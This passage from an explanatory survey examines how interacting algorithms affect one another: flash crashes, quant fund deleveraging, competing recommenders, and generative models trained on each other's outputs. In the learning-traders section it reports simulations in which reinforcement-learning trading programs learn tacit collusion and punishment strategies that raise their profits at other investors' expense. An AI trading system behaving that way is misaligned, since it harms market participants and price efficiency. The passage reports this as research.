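This supports a simpler explanation than a feedback loop, one that doesn't require programs to react to one another's trading volume. If the firms that buy from sellers and hold until other buyers arrive can take on only a little risk, a large enough sale will use up that capacity, and the price must then fall until someone else is willing to buy.

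High-frequency traders could still have contributed to the crash without changing their behaviour. They usually sold just before a price drop. Over the three days before the crash, they made 34% of the sales that took up waiting buy orders, but 55% of such sales among the last 100 contracts before the best buying price fell. The pattern on 6 May was similar. In a normal market, new buy orders soon replace the ones these sales use up. When very few buy orders are waiting, the same selling can help to push the price down step by step. Their sale of 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause coincided with a further large fall.

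In a 2011 draft of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made it worse. In the abstract of the final version, they report only that these traders' trading pattern did not change. Both statements can be true, because a fixed trading rule that is harmless on most days can do harm on a day with almost no buyers.

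### A broken link between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, argue that the problem was a lack of arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY, an exchange-traded fund. Both track the S&P 500, so their prices should move together. If the E-mini's price falls relative to SPY's, arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell SPY until the gap closes. Their trades also let people selling E-minis reach buyers in the share market.

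In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen reports that prices for the same stocks drifted apart across trading venues before the crash, and that the stocks in which arbitrage first broke down were the first to crash. At the widest point, the E-mini was on sale for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. The large seller was left with only the buyers in its own market, which cost it an estimated $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or roughly 2–6% of the value of its order.

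This partly conflicts with the official findings, in which arbitrageurs spread the crash by buying E-minis and selling SPY. Trading firms told the regulators' staff that they were still doing this in the last minutes of the fall. Perhaps some were, but not enough to keep the prices together. If so, the link between the markets could have carried some of the selling into shares and, when it weakened, let the E-mini fall further. Links between learners can also have both stabilising and destabilising effects, as in pair C earlier.

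Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and Yueshen writes that the true cause is still not understood. *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (2012) reaches a related conclusion, that measures of how fragmented trading was across separate US share-trading venues helped to explain which prices moved most.

These accounts mostly describe different parts of the same event. The shortage of buyers explains why the price could fall so far, and the volume loop may explain why selling sped up as buyers disappeared. But the official summary doesn't measure the loop's strength, so it doesn't show how much of the fall the loop caused.

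### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading after a large price move. The market-wide breakers in force in 2010 were not triggered on 6 May, and the five-second pause covered only E-minis.

The pause probably worked by giving buyers time to return. The official summary describes less selling pressure and more interest in buying during those five seconds. The pause can't have worked by slowing the sell program, because it barely changed the previous minute's trading volume, on which the program based its sales, and the program then sold faster than before. But with only one such event, it is hard to rule out that the price was about to turn anyway.

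The SEC staff, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator responded with a trial of circuit breakers for individual securities. If a price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in that security stopped across all US markets for five minutes. The trial covered stocks in the S&P 500 from June 2010 and in the larger Russell 1000 from September.

Such a pause should apply to every market. If one market stops while another continues, arbitrageurs can't trade between them, which Menkveld and Yueshen consider a danger in itself. CME Group asked regulators for uniform price limits across all share and share-derivative markets, and for an end to stub quotes. By contrast, each firm chose the threshold for its own automatic pause, and none could see how many others were about to stop.

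### August 2007: the same trades at the same time

Funds that trade by algorithm can also lose money at the same time because they hold the same assets. In the week of 6 August 2007, many hedge funds that picked shares by statistical methods suffered unprecedented losses. These funds bought shares they expected to do well and bet against others, so that overall market moves would have little effect on them.

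*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) proposed that one or more large funds had to sell a portfolio quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral. The sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds also owned, and those funds then cut their own positions. The *Journal of Investment Management* version (2007) dates most of the selling to 7–9 August. Prices recovered much of the loss on the 10th, which suggests that the funds' strategies had not simply stopped working.

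Borrowing strengthens this kind of loop. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, holds $800 million of shares, and must keep its holdings at eight times its own money. If prices fall by 1%, it loses $8 million and has $92 million left, which supports only $736 million of shares. Its shares are now worth $792 million, so it has to sell $56 million. If selling this much lowers prices by another 0.3%, the next forced sale is about 0.3 times as large, and the disturbance dies out. If four such funds hold the same shares, their combined sales lower prices by 1.2%, and each round of sales is larger than the last.

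Each of the four would be stable alone, and none needs to know that the others exist. Their effects add up, as with the hedge funds that forecast the same price. The example leaves out the shares the funds bet against, but having to buy those back would cause losses in the same way.

Khandani and Lo had no records of the funds' trades, so they inferred the sequence from hedge fund returns and from simulating one simple strategy of this type. Their follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), used factor and transactions data to time the selling more closely. Its simulations suggest a short burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening of trading until 1 p.m. It also found that firms that normally provide capital to buy from sellers temporarily withdrew it, beginning on 8 August. In both crises, three years apart,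 a shortage of ready buyers turned large sales into large losses.

Such a large overlap in holdings might come from training. Funds that fit similar models to the same price history will tend to choose similar shares, and *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* notes a growing common component in the sector's returns. But the funds sold because of debt and risk limits, not because they had retrained their models.

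### Reaction is not evidence of retraining

The crash of May 2010 lasted minutes, and every account of it describes programs reacting within fixed rules. The sell program kept its target of 9% of trading volume throughout, and the high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern. The programs reacted to one another without retraining, so the crash is only indirect evidence about systems that learn from data shaped by one another.

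Flash crashes show that programs can strongly affect each other through prices and volumes alone, which is also how trading models would shape each other's training data. They don't show whether retraining would make the next crash better or worse. A model retrained on data from 6 May 2010 might learn that a sudden fall reverses within half an hour and buy during the next one, which would dampen it. Another might learn that a surge in volume comes before heavy losses and withdraw sooner. If many firms' models learned to withdraw, the next large seller would find even fewer buyers.

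### Traders that learn

The closest evidence on learning traders comes from simulations. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) built a model market in which some traders have private information about an asset's value, then replaced those traders with reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the programs as Q-learners, the same type as in the pricing simulations, playing a version of the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 trading game.

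In such a game, an informed trader who buys heavily pushes the price towards the asset's true value, revealing the information. Each trader would earn more if all traded cautiously, but each has an incentive to trade more than the others. The learning programs learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition, without agreement, communication or intent.

Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happens. One is a price-trigger strategy, in which programs hold back while the price moves normally and trade aggressively after a move that suggests one of them has stopped holding back. It resembles the punishments that pricing programs learned in simulated goods markets. The strategy arises when there is little random trading and many other investors trade without regard to information about value. With more random trading, a program couldn't tell a rival's large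 order from noise.

In other conditions the cause is a learning error that the researchers call over-pruning, in which programs discard good strategies after bad luck. Suppose that aggressive trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 8, and that a program moves its estimate 15% of the way towards each new result. One loss of 20 lowers the estimate for aggressive trading from 10 to 5.5. The program switches to cautious trading and, once it stops experimenting, gets no new results that would correct the estimate. A lucky profit of 40 would raise the estimate to 14.5, but the program would then keep trading aggressively, and later results would correct the error. Only underestimates last, and they mostly affect aggressive strategies, whose results vary more.

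Economists call this outcome a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each trader's beliefs fit everything it observes but may be wrong about actions it no longer tries. Performatively stable models have the same weakness.

This is evidence of harm from coupled learning, but not of instability. Yang notes that the study concerns how the programs behave once learning has stabilised, so it provides little evidence about swings along the way. In an earlier version of the study, Dou and colleagues found that prices can become less informative and that market liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, can fall. Both crises above began with large sales in markets that couldn't absorb them. If real trading programs learned to behave like the simulated ones, a sale of a given size could move prices further, even if the programs never oscillated.

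## Do recommenders competing for the same users destabilise one another?

Recommenders that compete for users tend to make each other more different, but in the standard models they then settle instead of cycling. People choose a platform partly by how well it serves them, so when one platform improves, its rival gets data from a different mix of people. What people see on one platform can also change their tastes or what creators make, so the rival may train on different behaviour even if nobody has switched.

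### Two groups, two recommenders

Suppose half of all users want videos at 0 on a scale from calm to frantic, and the other half want 10. Two recommenders start at 4 and 6. Each group picks the closer one, so the first recommender gets data only from users who want 0, and the second only from users who want 10. After one retraining they move to 0 and 10, and further retraining changes nothing. A single recommender would train on both groups and settle at 5, with a squared error of 25 for every user.

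The coupling destabilises the state in which both recommenders sit midway between the two groups of users. If both start at exactly 5 and each serves half of each group, both refit to 5 and stay there. But if one moves to 5.1, everyone who wants 10 switches to it, and the next retraining moves that recommender to 10 and the other to 0. As in the Bank Game, a tiny change in one model can move a whole group of users.

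The outcome also depends on where the recommenders start. If they start at 12 and 16, both groups of users pick the one at 12, which moves to 5 when it retrains. The other gets no users and so no new data, and it stays at 16, too far from both groups to attract either.

### A small third group

Now suppose the two large groups each make up 48% of users, and a third group of 4% wants something else. In the rows where two recommenders start at 4 and 6, the third group picks the second recommender and pulls it away from 10.

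| Situation | Recommenders rest at | Average squared error | Third group misses by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third group wants 20, one recommender | 5.6 | 32.6 | 14.4 |
| Third group wants 20, two recommenders starting at 4 and 6 | 0 and 10.8 | 3.7 | 9.2 |
| Third group wants 100, two recommenders starting at 4 and 6 | 0 and 16.9 | 299 | 83.1 |
| Third group wants 100, best arrangement of two recommenders | 5 and 100 | 24 | 0 |

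When the third group wants 20, competition helps it a little, but it is still badly served. No other arrangement of two recommenders has a lower average error. When the group wants 100, the two recommenders get stuck in an arrangement about 12 times worse than the best one. People who want 10 are 6.9 away from their own recommender and 10 away from the other, so they have no reason to switch.

The last two rows adapt an example from *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* by Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022). They proved that, apart from some fragile exceptions, every stable outcome in their model assigns each group to a single learner. In a simulation based on Californian census data, three learners predicted commuting times for six racial groups, and each group ended up with a single learner.

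### Why the total error never rises

Dean and colleagues track the total error. For each group and learner, they multiply the group's size, the share of its use that goes to that learner, and the group's average loss with that learner, then add up the results.

In each round, groups of users first shift towards learners that serve them better while the models stay fixed, which lowers each group's average loss. The learners then refit while the users stay put, which lowers each learner's average loss on its own users. Neither step can raise the total loss across all users, and each round lowers it unless it is already at a local minimum. This rules out cycles, as the potential function does in Piliouras and Yu's system.

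The two steps work like k-means clustering, which assigns data points to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Like k-means, the process can stop at a poor solution. The result covers gradient steps and full refits, gradual and sudden switching, and learners that update at different times. It holds however sharply users respond.

Retraining can still make some groups worse off. If the second recommender is at 10 when the people who want 20 arrive, retraining moves it to 10.8. The newcomers' squared error falls from 100 to 85, while the squared error for people who want 10 rises from 0 to 0.6. The total, weighted by group size, falls from 4 to 3.7.

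### What brings cycles back?

The argument depends on users and learners sharing a goal, here low prediction error. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (Shekhtman and Dean, 2024) studies users, such as loan applicants, who want approval whether or not they deserve it.

Their example has five users and two services, which we can think of as lenders. Two applicants have both a high income and high savings, and only they repay. Of the other three, one has only the income, one only the savings, and one neither. Lender A approves anyone with a high income, and lender B anyone with high savings. The applicant with only a high income goes to A and defaults. A's latest records now show that savings separate good borrowers from bad, so A switches to B's rule. Likewise, the applicant with only high savings defaults at B, and B switches to A's rule. The two defaulters then swap lenders, and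 the cycle repeats forever.

The alternation comes from forgetting past data rather than from coupling. A single lender that trained only on its latest customers would alternate between the same two rules. Shekhtman and Dean proved that if lenders give past data any weight, they reach a state with no errors in finite time, provided that some rule classifies everyone correctly and that lenders don't change rules without a reason. In a simulation of five banks screening banknotes for forgeries, two kept oscillating when the banks ignored past data, but all five settled after four rounds when they used it.

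Coupling itself can cause cycles if the learners maximise market share instead of accuracy. Suppose 60% of users want a comedy and 40% a thriller, and two services can each recommend only one of them. Users go to the service that suits them, or to the better-known one if both recommend the same thing. The lesser-known service gains by being different and the better-known one by copying it, so the first keeps switching away and the second keeps following. If either stopped adjusting, the other would move at most once more. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) studies providers that maximise market share, and when their reputations are unequal it has to use equilibria in which providers choose at random. The comedy example suggests why, since no fixed pair of recommendations in it is stable.

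### Does competition serve users better?

If the providers are equally well known, the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues can reach a stable state, but better predictions may then leave users worse off. Suppose again that 60% of users want the comedy and 40% want the thriller, and that three services compete. Two recommend the comedy and one recommends the thriller, so every user can find a suitable recommendation, whereas a single service would fail 40% of them.

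Now suppose the services learn their users' ages. Among the younger half, 60% want the thriller, and among the older half, 80% want the comedy. A single service would now fail only 30% of users. With three services, one that recommended the thriller to older users would win 20% of them, but it would win a third by recommending the comedy like the others. All three therefore recommend the comedy to older users, and the older thriller fans, who are 10% of all users, are not offered the film they want. In this two-option setting, no service caters to a minority whose share of its group is smaller than one divided by the number of services.

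Jagadeesan and colleagues found similar reversals in simulations with image classifiers, where better image features sometimes led to more errors for users. The zero-error result depends on the strong assumption that users know which service will be right for them.

In *Competing AI* (2020), Ginart, Zhang and colleagues simulated users who arrive one at a time and choose among predictors, with only the chosen predictor getting each user's data. When users chose at random, four predictors trained to recognise hand postures performed about equally well. When users could usually tell which predictor would be right, each one became very good at one or two postures and did badly on the rest. This specialisation came from chance differences in the predictors' small starting datasets.

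They then ran competing recommenders for 200,000 rounds, with users who remembered how good each one's past suggestions had been. Here too, users did worse with too few or too many recommenders. Dean and colleagues are more optimistic about adding learners because they assume each one has unlimited data. With a fixed number of users, every new competitor leaves less data for the others. Even without that limit, some groups in Dean and colleagues' simulations ended up worse off as learners joined.

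Loyalty makes specialisation more harmful to the platforms themselves. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026), some users stick with a favourite platform and others go wherever the error is lowest. The learners still converge, but a learner can end up with an arbitrarily high error on the whole population even though a good model for everyone exists. It never gets data from the people it serves badly, so it can't learn to serve them. The paper calls this the overspecialisation trap.

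A learner can escape by collecting rival models' predictions for people it doesn't serve and training on those predictions. In a simulation with five recommenders and film ratings from about 69,000 real users, this cut one recommender's error from about 6.2 to 3.5, but the researchers used a clustering algorithm to decide which recommender each user favoured. Their proof covers predictions collected once, at the start. They warn that platforms might become unstable if they kept querying one another while all of them retrained.

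### Do real users move?

The best measurements of real users switching platforms come from the US Federal Trade Commission's lawsuit accusing Meta of holding a monopoly in social networking. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta, largely because users moved readily between Meta's apps and TikTok or YouTube.

John List, an expert witness for Meta, tracked the phones of 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Those who were paid cut their time by about two-thirds. Among those avoiding Instagram, TikTok's share of the freed time was 2.7 times its earlier share of their time. After India banned TikTok in 2020, time spent on Instagram there rose 150% in nine months, compared with about 25% in a comparison group built from other countries. When TikTok went offline in the US for about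 half a day in January 2025, Instagram use was 58% or 72% higher than on earlier weekends, depending on the measure.

What happens to one platform can quickly change how much data another receives. But these users responded to payments, a ban and an outage, not to a rival's better predictions, and nobody measured how the recommenders' models changed afterwards.

The court also found that the apps had become more alike, whereas the theory predicts specialisation. Americans now spend most of their time on Instagram watching short videos, mainly from strangers and chosen by an algorithm, much as on TikTok. One reason may be that firms copy rivals to win new users, while the learners in these models fit only their existing users. Many people also use several apps a day, so no platform has a group of users to itself.

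AI agents that shop on a user's behalf could make users even less tied to any one platform. In simulations in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026), the item a user wanted was among the candidates about a fifth of the time when the user committed to one platform, and nearly nine-tenths of the time when an agent queried several. However, adding more platforms made the agent less likely to shortlist or buy that item, because it had more candidates to consider.

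### Learning from tastes that a rival has changed

A recommender can reduce its prediction error by learning what people want or, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put it, by steering them towards something easier to predict. When two platforms share users, one can learn tastes that the other has shaped.

Suppose a person's taste each week is 40% an innate taste of 10 and 60% the average of what two platforms recommended the week before. Each platform then recommends the taste it has just recorded. If platform A starts by recommending 20 and platform B by recommending 10, the person's taste moves to 13, and both platforms recommend 13, then 11.8, then 11.1. B's first recommendation matched the innate taste, but A's error makes B's later ones too high. The error fades because the innate taste keeps pulling the person back towards 10. If taste depended only on the recommendations, it would stay at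 15, and both platforms would see their recommendations match the taste they recorded.

This coupling is reinforcing, so it doesn't cause cycles by itself. Like the funds that divide one fund's capital, the two platforms together have no more influence than one platform with all of the person's attention. If people instead tired of what they had just seen, the recommenders could overshoot, but a single recommender could too.

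Evidence on drifting tastes comes mainly from simulations of one platform at a time. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), simulated users who kept consuming whatever they saw ended up with opinions that closely matched the recommendations, while those who reacted by consuming less kept their original opinions. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) starts from real datasets and simulates recommenders that periodically retrain on the choices they have influenced. Each person's consumption became less varied over time under every recommender tested.

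A dispute between TikTok and the record label Universal Music Group made it possible to measure spillovers between platforms. Universal removed its music from TikTok from February to May 2024, while Sony and Warner left theirs up. *The Value of Silence* (Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares daily plays of the three labels' tracks on Spotify and YouTube. Universal's plays didn't change significantly overall. Plays of its songs that had been on TikTok rose by 2–3%, probably because people who could no longer hear them there went elsewhere. Plays of its songs that had never been on TikTok fell by about 2%, mainly for artists who had other songs there, which suggests that users had been discovering artists on TikTok and then looking up the rest of their work.

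Removing songs from TikTok thus slightly changed the data that other recommenders could train on. The direction of the effect is disputed, because another team studying the same removal found that plays of the removed songs fell. Neither result shows whether Spotify's or YouTube's recommendations changed in response.

### Creators who serve several platforms

Creators also adapt to what they believe recommenders reward. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) describes earlier research in which some creators came to think that algorithms favour provocative content and adjusted what they made.

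Theoretical results differ on how much harm this does. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023) considers a platform that shows each user the K most relevant items, while creators compete for engagement using no-regret methods. The loss to users is at most a small constant fraction, which depends on K and on how random users' choices are. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), creators also choose how much effort to make. If the platform rewards only relevance, they have no reason to make any, so quality collapses and viewers leave. In *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025), creators respond to the platform's estimates of its users, so how heavily the platform smooths those estimates changes what creators produce.

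All three models have a single platform, but a short video made for TikTok will also work on Instagram or YouTube. Suppose viewers on one platform like 20-second videos and viewers on another like 60-second ones. Each recommender can learn only from videos that exist, so it ends up favouring a length halfway between the one its viewers like and the one creators supply. If creators make separate videos for each platform, the recommenders settle on 20 and 60 seconds. If creators make one video for both platforms, and its length is the average of the two favoured lengths, the recommenders settle on 30 and 50 seconds.

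The response matrix here is (0.25, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25), with a spectral radius of 0.5, so the two recommenders settle smoothly. Creators who serve both platforms make the recommenders more alike, whereas users who choose between platforms make them more different. Shared creators could be part of why the apps in the Meta case became more alike, although firms copying each other's features would explain it at least as well.

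## What happens when generative models are trained on each other's outputs?

Generative models that train on each other's outputs usually become more alike. They also get worse if too little of their training data comes from people. The evidence comes from a handful of small experiments and simplified mathematical models, none of which has produced lasting oscillation. Generative models affect each other more directly than recommenders do, because no user or creator has to react first.

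### How a single model collapses

In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied a sequence of language models, each trained on text generated by the one before. They called the resulting degradation model collapse, and *Nature* published the work in 2024. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues found much the same with image generators.

When generative models train on each other's outputs, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of human text. A training sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model fitted to such a sample never produces the word, so models trained on its output can't learn it. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, ran 192 such chains of retraining with GPT-2, a small language model. The share of two-word sequences that were distinct fell from 68% to 38%.

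If half of each sample is human text, the word can come back. The human half includes it in 39% of rounds, so the chance of missing it five rounds in a row is 8%.

Real data also stop errors from building up. Suppose a model estimates a single number, such as average sentence length, and each fit adds a random error with a variance of 1. If the model trains only on its own output, each version keeps all the earlier errors, and the variance after 50 rounds is 50. If half the data are real, each round halves the earlier error before adding a new one, and the variance never exceeds 1.33. With a tenth real data, it stays below 5.3.

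### How models come to train on one another

Much of the training on other models' outputs is accidental. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed developers' published descriptions of large language models and found that most relied on text scraped from the web, often from the same sources. GPT, Llama and PaLM all used Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A developer that scrapes the web today also collects text that people have written with other companies' models.

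Estimates of how much online text is AI-generated vary widely. Vu and colleagues cite a finding that AI wrote up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. Wang cites a projection that up to 74% of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI wrote or altered. Wang also cites a measurement that AI text among top-ranked search results roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. The 74% figure counts a page with one AI-edited paragraph the same as a page that AI wrote entirely, so the share of AI-written words must be lower.

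Other transfers are deliberate. In distillation, a developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, on a stronger model's answers. Orca learned this way from synthetic instruction data. The early Phi models trained partly on synthetic textbooks, and a later one on synthetic data meant to fill gaps in mathematical reasoning. The image generator PixArt-α trained on data refined with another model, LLaVA.

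### The network and its stability condition

In the network that Wei and colleagues describe, where arrows show which models train on which, all the models start out fitted to their own real data. In each round they all generate data, and model i then chooses the parameters that maximise

fit to its real data + λᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × fit to model j's latest output.

Fit here means the average log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives the data a higher probability. The weight wᵢⱼ is the fraction of model i's synthetic data that comes from source j, so each model's weights add up to one.

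Training on each other's outputs changes what the models converge to. Suppose each model learns a single number, and the real data average 1 for the first model and −1 for the second. Trained separately, they would converge to those values. If each also trains on an equal amount of the other's output, its new value is the average of its real data's mean and the other model's old value, and the two models converge to 1/3 and −1/3. Any deviation from these values halves each round, so the equilibrium is stable.

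For more general models, Wei and colleagues calculate how strongly each model can amplify a disturbance that reaches it through synthetic data:

βᵢ = λᵢMᵢ / (αᵢ + λᵢ(αᵢ − Lᵢεᵢ)).

The numerator measures the influence of the source models. Mᵢ limits how much a small change in any source model can change the slope of model i's training objective, and λᵢ is the weight of the synthetic data. The denominator is the curvature of that objective, which resists changes in the parameters. Real data contribute αᵢ to this curvature. Synthetic data contribute somewhat less for the same weight, because they can differ from the real data by up to εᵢ, and each unit of difference can remove up to Lᵢ of curvature.

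Multiplying each βᵢ by the weights wᵢⱼ gives a matrix much like the reflexivity matrix. If its spectral radius is below one, the models return to their resting point after any small disturbance. For example, if M and α are both 1 and the synthetic data match the real data, β equals the synthetic share of the data, so the models are stable as long as their training data include some real data. If M is 1.8, β reaches one when the synthetic share is 56%.

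With one model, the stability condition reduces to an earlier result by Quentin Bertrand and colleagues, λ < α/(2Lε). The better a model fits the real data, the more synthetic data it can be trained on without becoming unstable.

The guarantee is weaker than the one from the reflexivity matrix. It assumes that a resting point exists and covers only small disturbances around it.

### The loop with the largest average gain

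A disturbance in one model can return to it only through a loop of arrows. In a loop of three models with matrix entries of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, it comes back multiplied by 0.36. The average factor per round is the cube root of that, 0.71, which Wei and colleagues call the cycle gain. Because the matrix has no negative entries, disturbances along other routes can add to this one but can't cancel it, so the spectral radius is at least as large as the largest cycle gain. Because the gain is an average per round, a long loop and a short one with the same entry at every step have the same gain.

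The floor can be far below the spectral radius. Wei and colleagues built a simple four-model system in which everything can be calculated exactly. One model's output has 1.8 times as much effect as the others' on the models that train on it. The first three columns of numbers are for data that are half synthetic, and the last gives the synthetic share at which the system actually becomes unstable.

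| Network | True factor per round | Spectral radius in the test | Largest loop gain | Unstable above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model trains only on its own output | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 55.6% |
| Ring with weak links | 0.606 | 0.700 | 0.450 | 82.5% |
| Ring with strong links | 0.582 | 0.674 | 0.604 | 86.0% |
| Every model trains on all four | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.225 | 83.3% |

No loop in the last network has a gain above 0.225, but the test gives 0.9 because many weak loops act at once. In the strong ring, the largest loop gain is higher than the true factor. This is possible because the test's result is always at least as large as the largest gain, and the test overestimates the true factor. If a loop has a gain above one, the test can't guarantee stability, but the models may still be stable.

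The isolated models are the least stable of the four systems. When isolated, the influential model trains on its own output, which has 1.8 times the normal effect. When the models are linked, it trains partly on the output of steadier models, and the others can absorb its influence. As in pair C, coupling makes the system more stable.

### Four image models

Wei and colleagues also ran the process with four real image generators. Two were diffusion models, which turn noise into images by removing it step by step, and two used a related method called flow matching. All had already trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. In each round, every model generated 10,000 images, then trained briefly on a mixture of 10,000 real and synthetic ones. The researchers varied the synthetic share and the network, and measured quality by FID, a distance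 between generated and real images where lower is better.

Quality fell in every network as the share of synthetic data rose, though some models were more sensitive than others. The other results didn't follow a simple pattern. Isolated models and the weak ring behaved differently although their networks have the same spectral norm, a standard measure of overall strength. The two rings behaved differently although they have the same arrows. Quality fell less in the densely linked network, which has shorter loops, than in the strong ring.

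Shorter loops sometimes did more damage in a companion experiment, in which the models learned to generate points in a plane. One of the four models, a generative adversarial network, was erratic in almost every arrangement. When it was directly in a strong loop, all four models got worse. The damage was smaller in a similar arrangement that kept it out of the main loops. Which models are in a loop therefore seems to matter more than how long the loop is.

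These results fit the theory but don't test its threshold, because the researchers don't report the spectral radius for the real image generators. They also ran each CIFAR-10 experiment only once.

### How much variety survives?

Stable models may still end up nearly identical. Wei and colleagues measure diversity by representing each model's average output as a point and taking the mean squared distance of the points from their centre. They proved that, at rest,

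diversity of the models ≤ diversity of their real data / (1 + λμ)².

This bound assumes that links are equally strong in both directions, that all the models use the same λ, and that each reproduces its training mixture accurately. μ measures how well connected the network is, and is the second-smallest eigenvalue of I − W, where W is the matrix of weights wᵢⱼ and I is the identity matrix. If the network splits into separate groups, μ is zero and the bound allows all the original diversity to survive.

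If two models each draw half their synthetic data from their own outputs and half from the other's, W = (0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5). The eigenvalues of I − W are 0 and 1, so μ is 1. If the real data average 1 for one model and −1 for the other, their diversity is 1, and the pooled synthetic data average zero. With equal amounts of synthetic and real data, each model ends up halfway between its own real average and zero, at 0.5 or −0.5, and diversity falls to a quarter. With three times as much synthetic as real data, they end up at 0.25 and −0.25, and diversity falls to a sixteenth.

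For networks with uneven links, the proved bound is too loose to be useful. It is always at least twice the diversity of the real data, so it can't show that diversity falls. The evidence for those networks comes from the four image models, one of which got real pictures from all ten classes while the others got pictures from only two or three each. More synthetic data and denser links generally made the models more alike. The isolated models were an exception, staying different because each broke down in its own way.

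### Three language models with different subjects

A model can improve by becoming more like others if it learns something it lacked. Vu and colleagues tested this with three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model from Facebook, over 15 generations. One copy's private data were science questions, another's were grade-school maths problems, and the third's were grade-school science questions. All three also shared a public collection of books. Each copy trained on 12,500 examples per generation, of which none, half or all came from the three copies' latest output.

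Without exchange, the copies did worse on each other's subjects. In one comparison, a copy's error on test questions from another's subject was about 3, compared with about 2 for the copy trained on that subject. When half the data came from the shared output, both had an error of about 2. Some of this gain may come from the design, because each copy wrote its output by continuing prompts from its private data, which could pass parts of that data to the others.

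Vu and colleagues also analysed a simpler version in which each model fits a linear formula. Under fairly mild conditions, the models settle if some of the data are real. With only synthetic data, the variance of their errors grows in proportion to the number of generations. A small or moderate share of synthetic data produced better models than no exchange, and the gain was larger when more of the real data were private.

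### When words train pictures and pictures train words

Different kinds of model can also train each other. On a social media platform, one model might suggest hashtags while another makes images for them, and each might then train on what the other produced. *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (Gao and Li, 2025) simulates a minimal version. The text model is a list of probabilities for five texts. The image model has a bell-shaped cloud of points for each text, each point representing an image. In each update, the text model draws 1,000 texts, calculates which text each resulting image probably came from, and adjusts its probabilities to match. The image model refits each cloud to the points it drew for that text.

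If one model stays fixed, the other still collapses. The images for each text become less varied because each refit to a limited sample loses a little of their spread, and rare texts lose it fastest because they get fewer images. By Gao and Li's approximate formula, the spread halves about every 630 rounds for a text with a probability of 0.34 and about every 110 rounds for a text with a probability of 0.06.

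The text model collapses faster when both models train. While the clouds overlap, an image gives little evidence about which text produced it, so the text model barely changes. After the clouds shrink and separate, retraining the text model amounts to counting its own random draws, and chance gradually pushes it towards a single text. It loses at most 0.1% of its variety per update on average, and the loss gets closer to that limit the more often the image model retrains. In the simulations, adding one image from the original distribution to every 1,000 generated ones was enough to keep a cloud from shrinking to nothing.

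Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, did a similar experiment with the real models Stable Diffusion, which makes images from captions, and BLIP-2, which writes captions for images. They started from 1,000 captioned photographs and trained for ten generations. They scored the captions with BLEU-4, which measures overlap with captions that people wrote.

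| Set-up | Image error (FID, lower is better) | Caption score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One model trains on its own output | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| A frozen partner relabels that output first | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Both models train | 312.5 | 0.009 |

In the second row, for example, the original BLIP-2 writes a new caption for each generated image before Stable Diffusion trains on it. The main difference between this row and the last row is whether the partner retrains, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of coupling. Retraining the partner raised the image error by 89 points, whereas the first two image results varied by only five to eight points. However, the frozen partner had learned from human data, so it served as an anchor to the real world and not only as a neutral baseline.

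Collapse didn't always reduce variety in this experiment. The images lost background detail, but the captions used a growing number of different words while becoming less grammatical. The images also grew more saturated with each generation, and a growing share of the people in them were women. When Hu and colleagues reduced the saturation after each generation, the shift towards women reversed for most of the ten occupations they examined.

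### Do more models protect one another?

If a model collapses by repeating its own mistakes, several different models might correct one another. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 language models. Each group started as copies of one small model, either OPT-125m or GPT-2, and divided about 800,000 tokens (pieces of words) of Wikipedia text between them. In each of ten rounds, the models wrote continuations of text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and redistributed as the next round's training data. Hodel and West measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives real test text a higher probability.

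The single model did best at first, then deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly, because each model had only a sixteenth of the text, but improved over time. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four did best. With a version of OPT almost three times as large, the group of 16 did best, because the larger models collapsed faster in groups of one or two. Replacing a tenth of the synthetic text with real text helped the single model most but hardly changed which group size was best.

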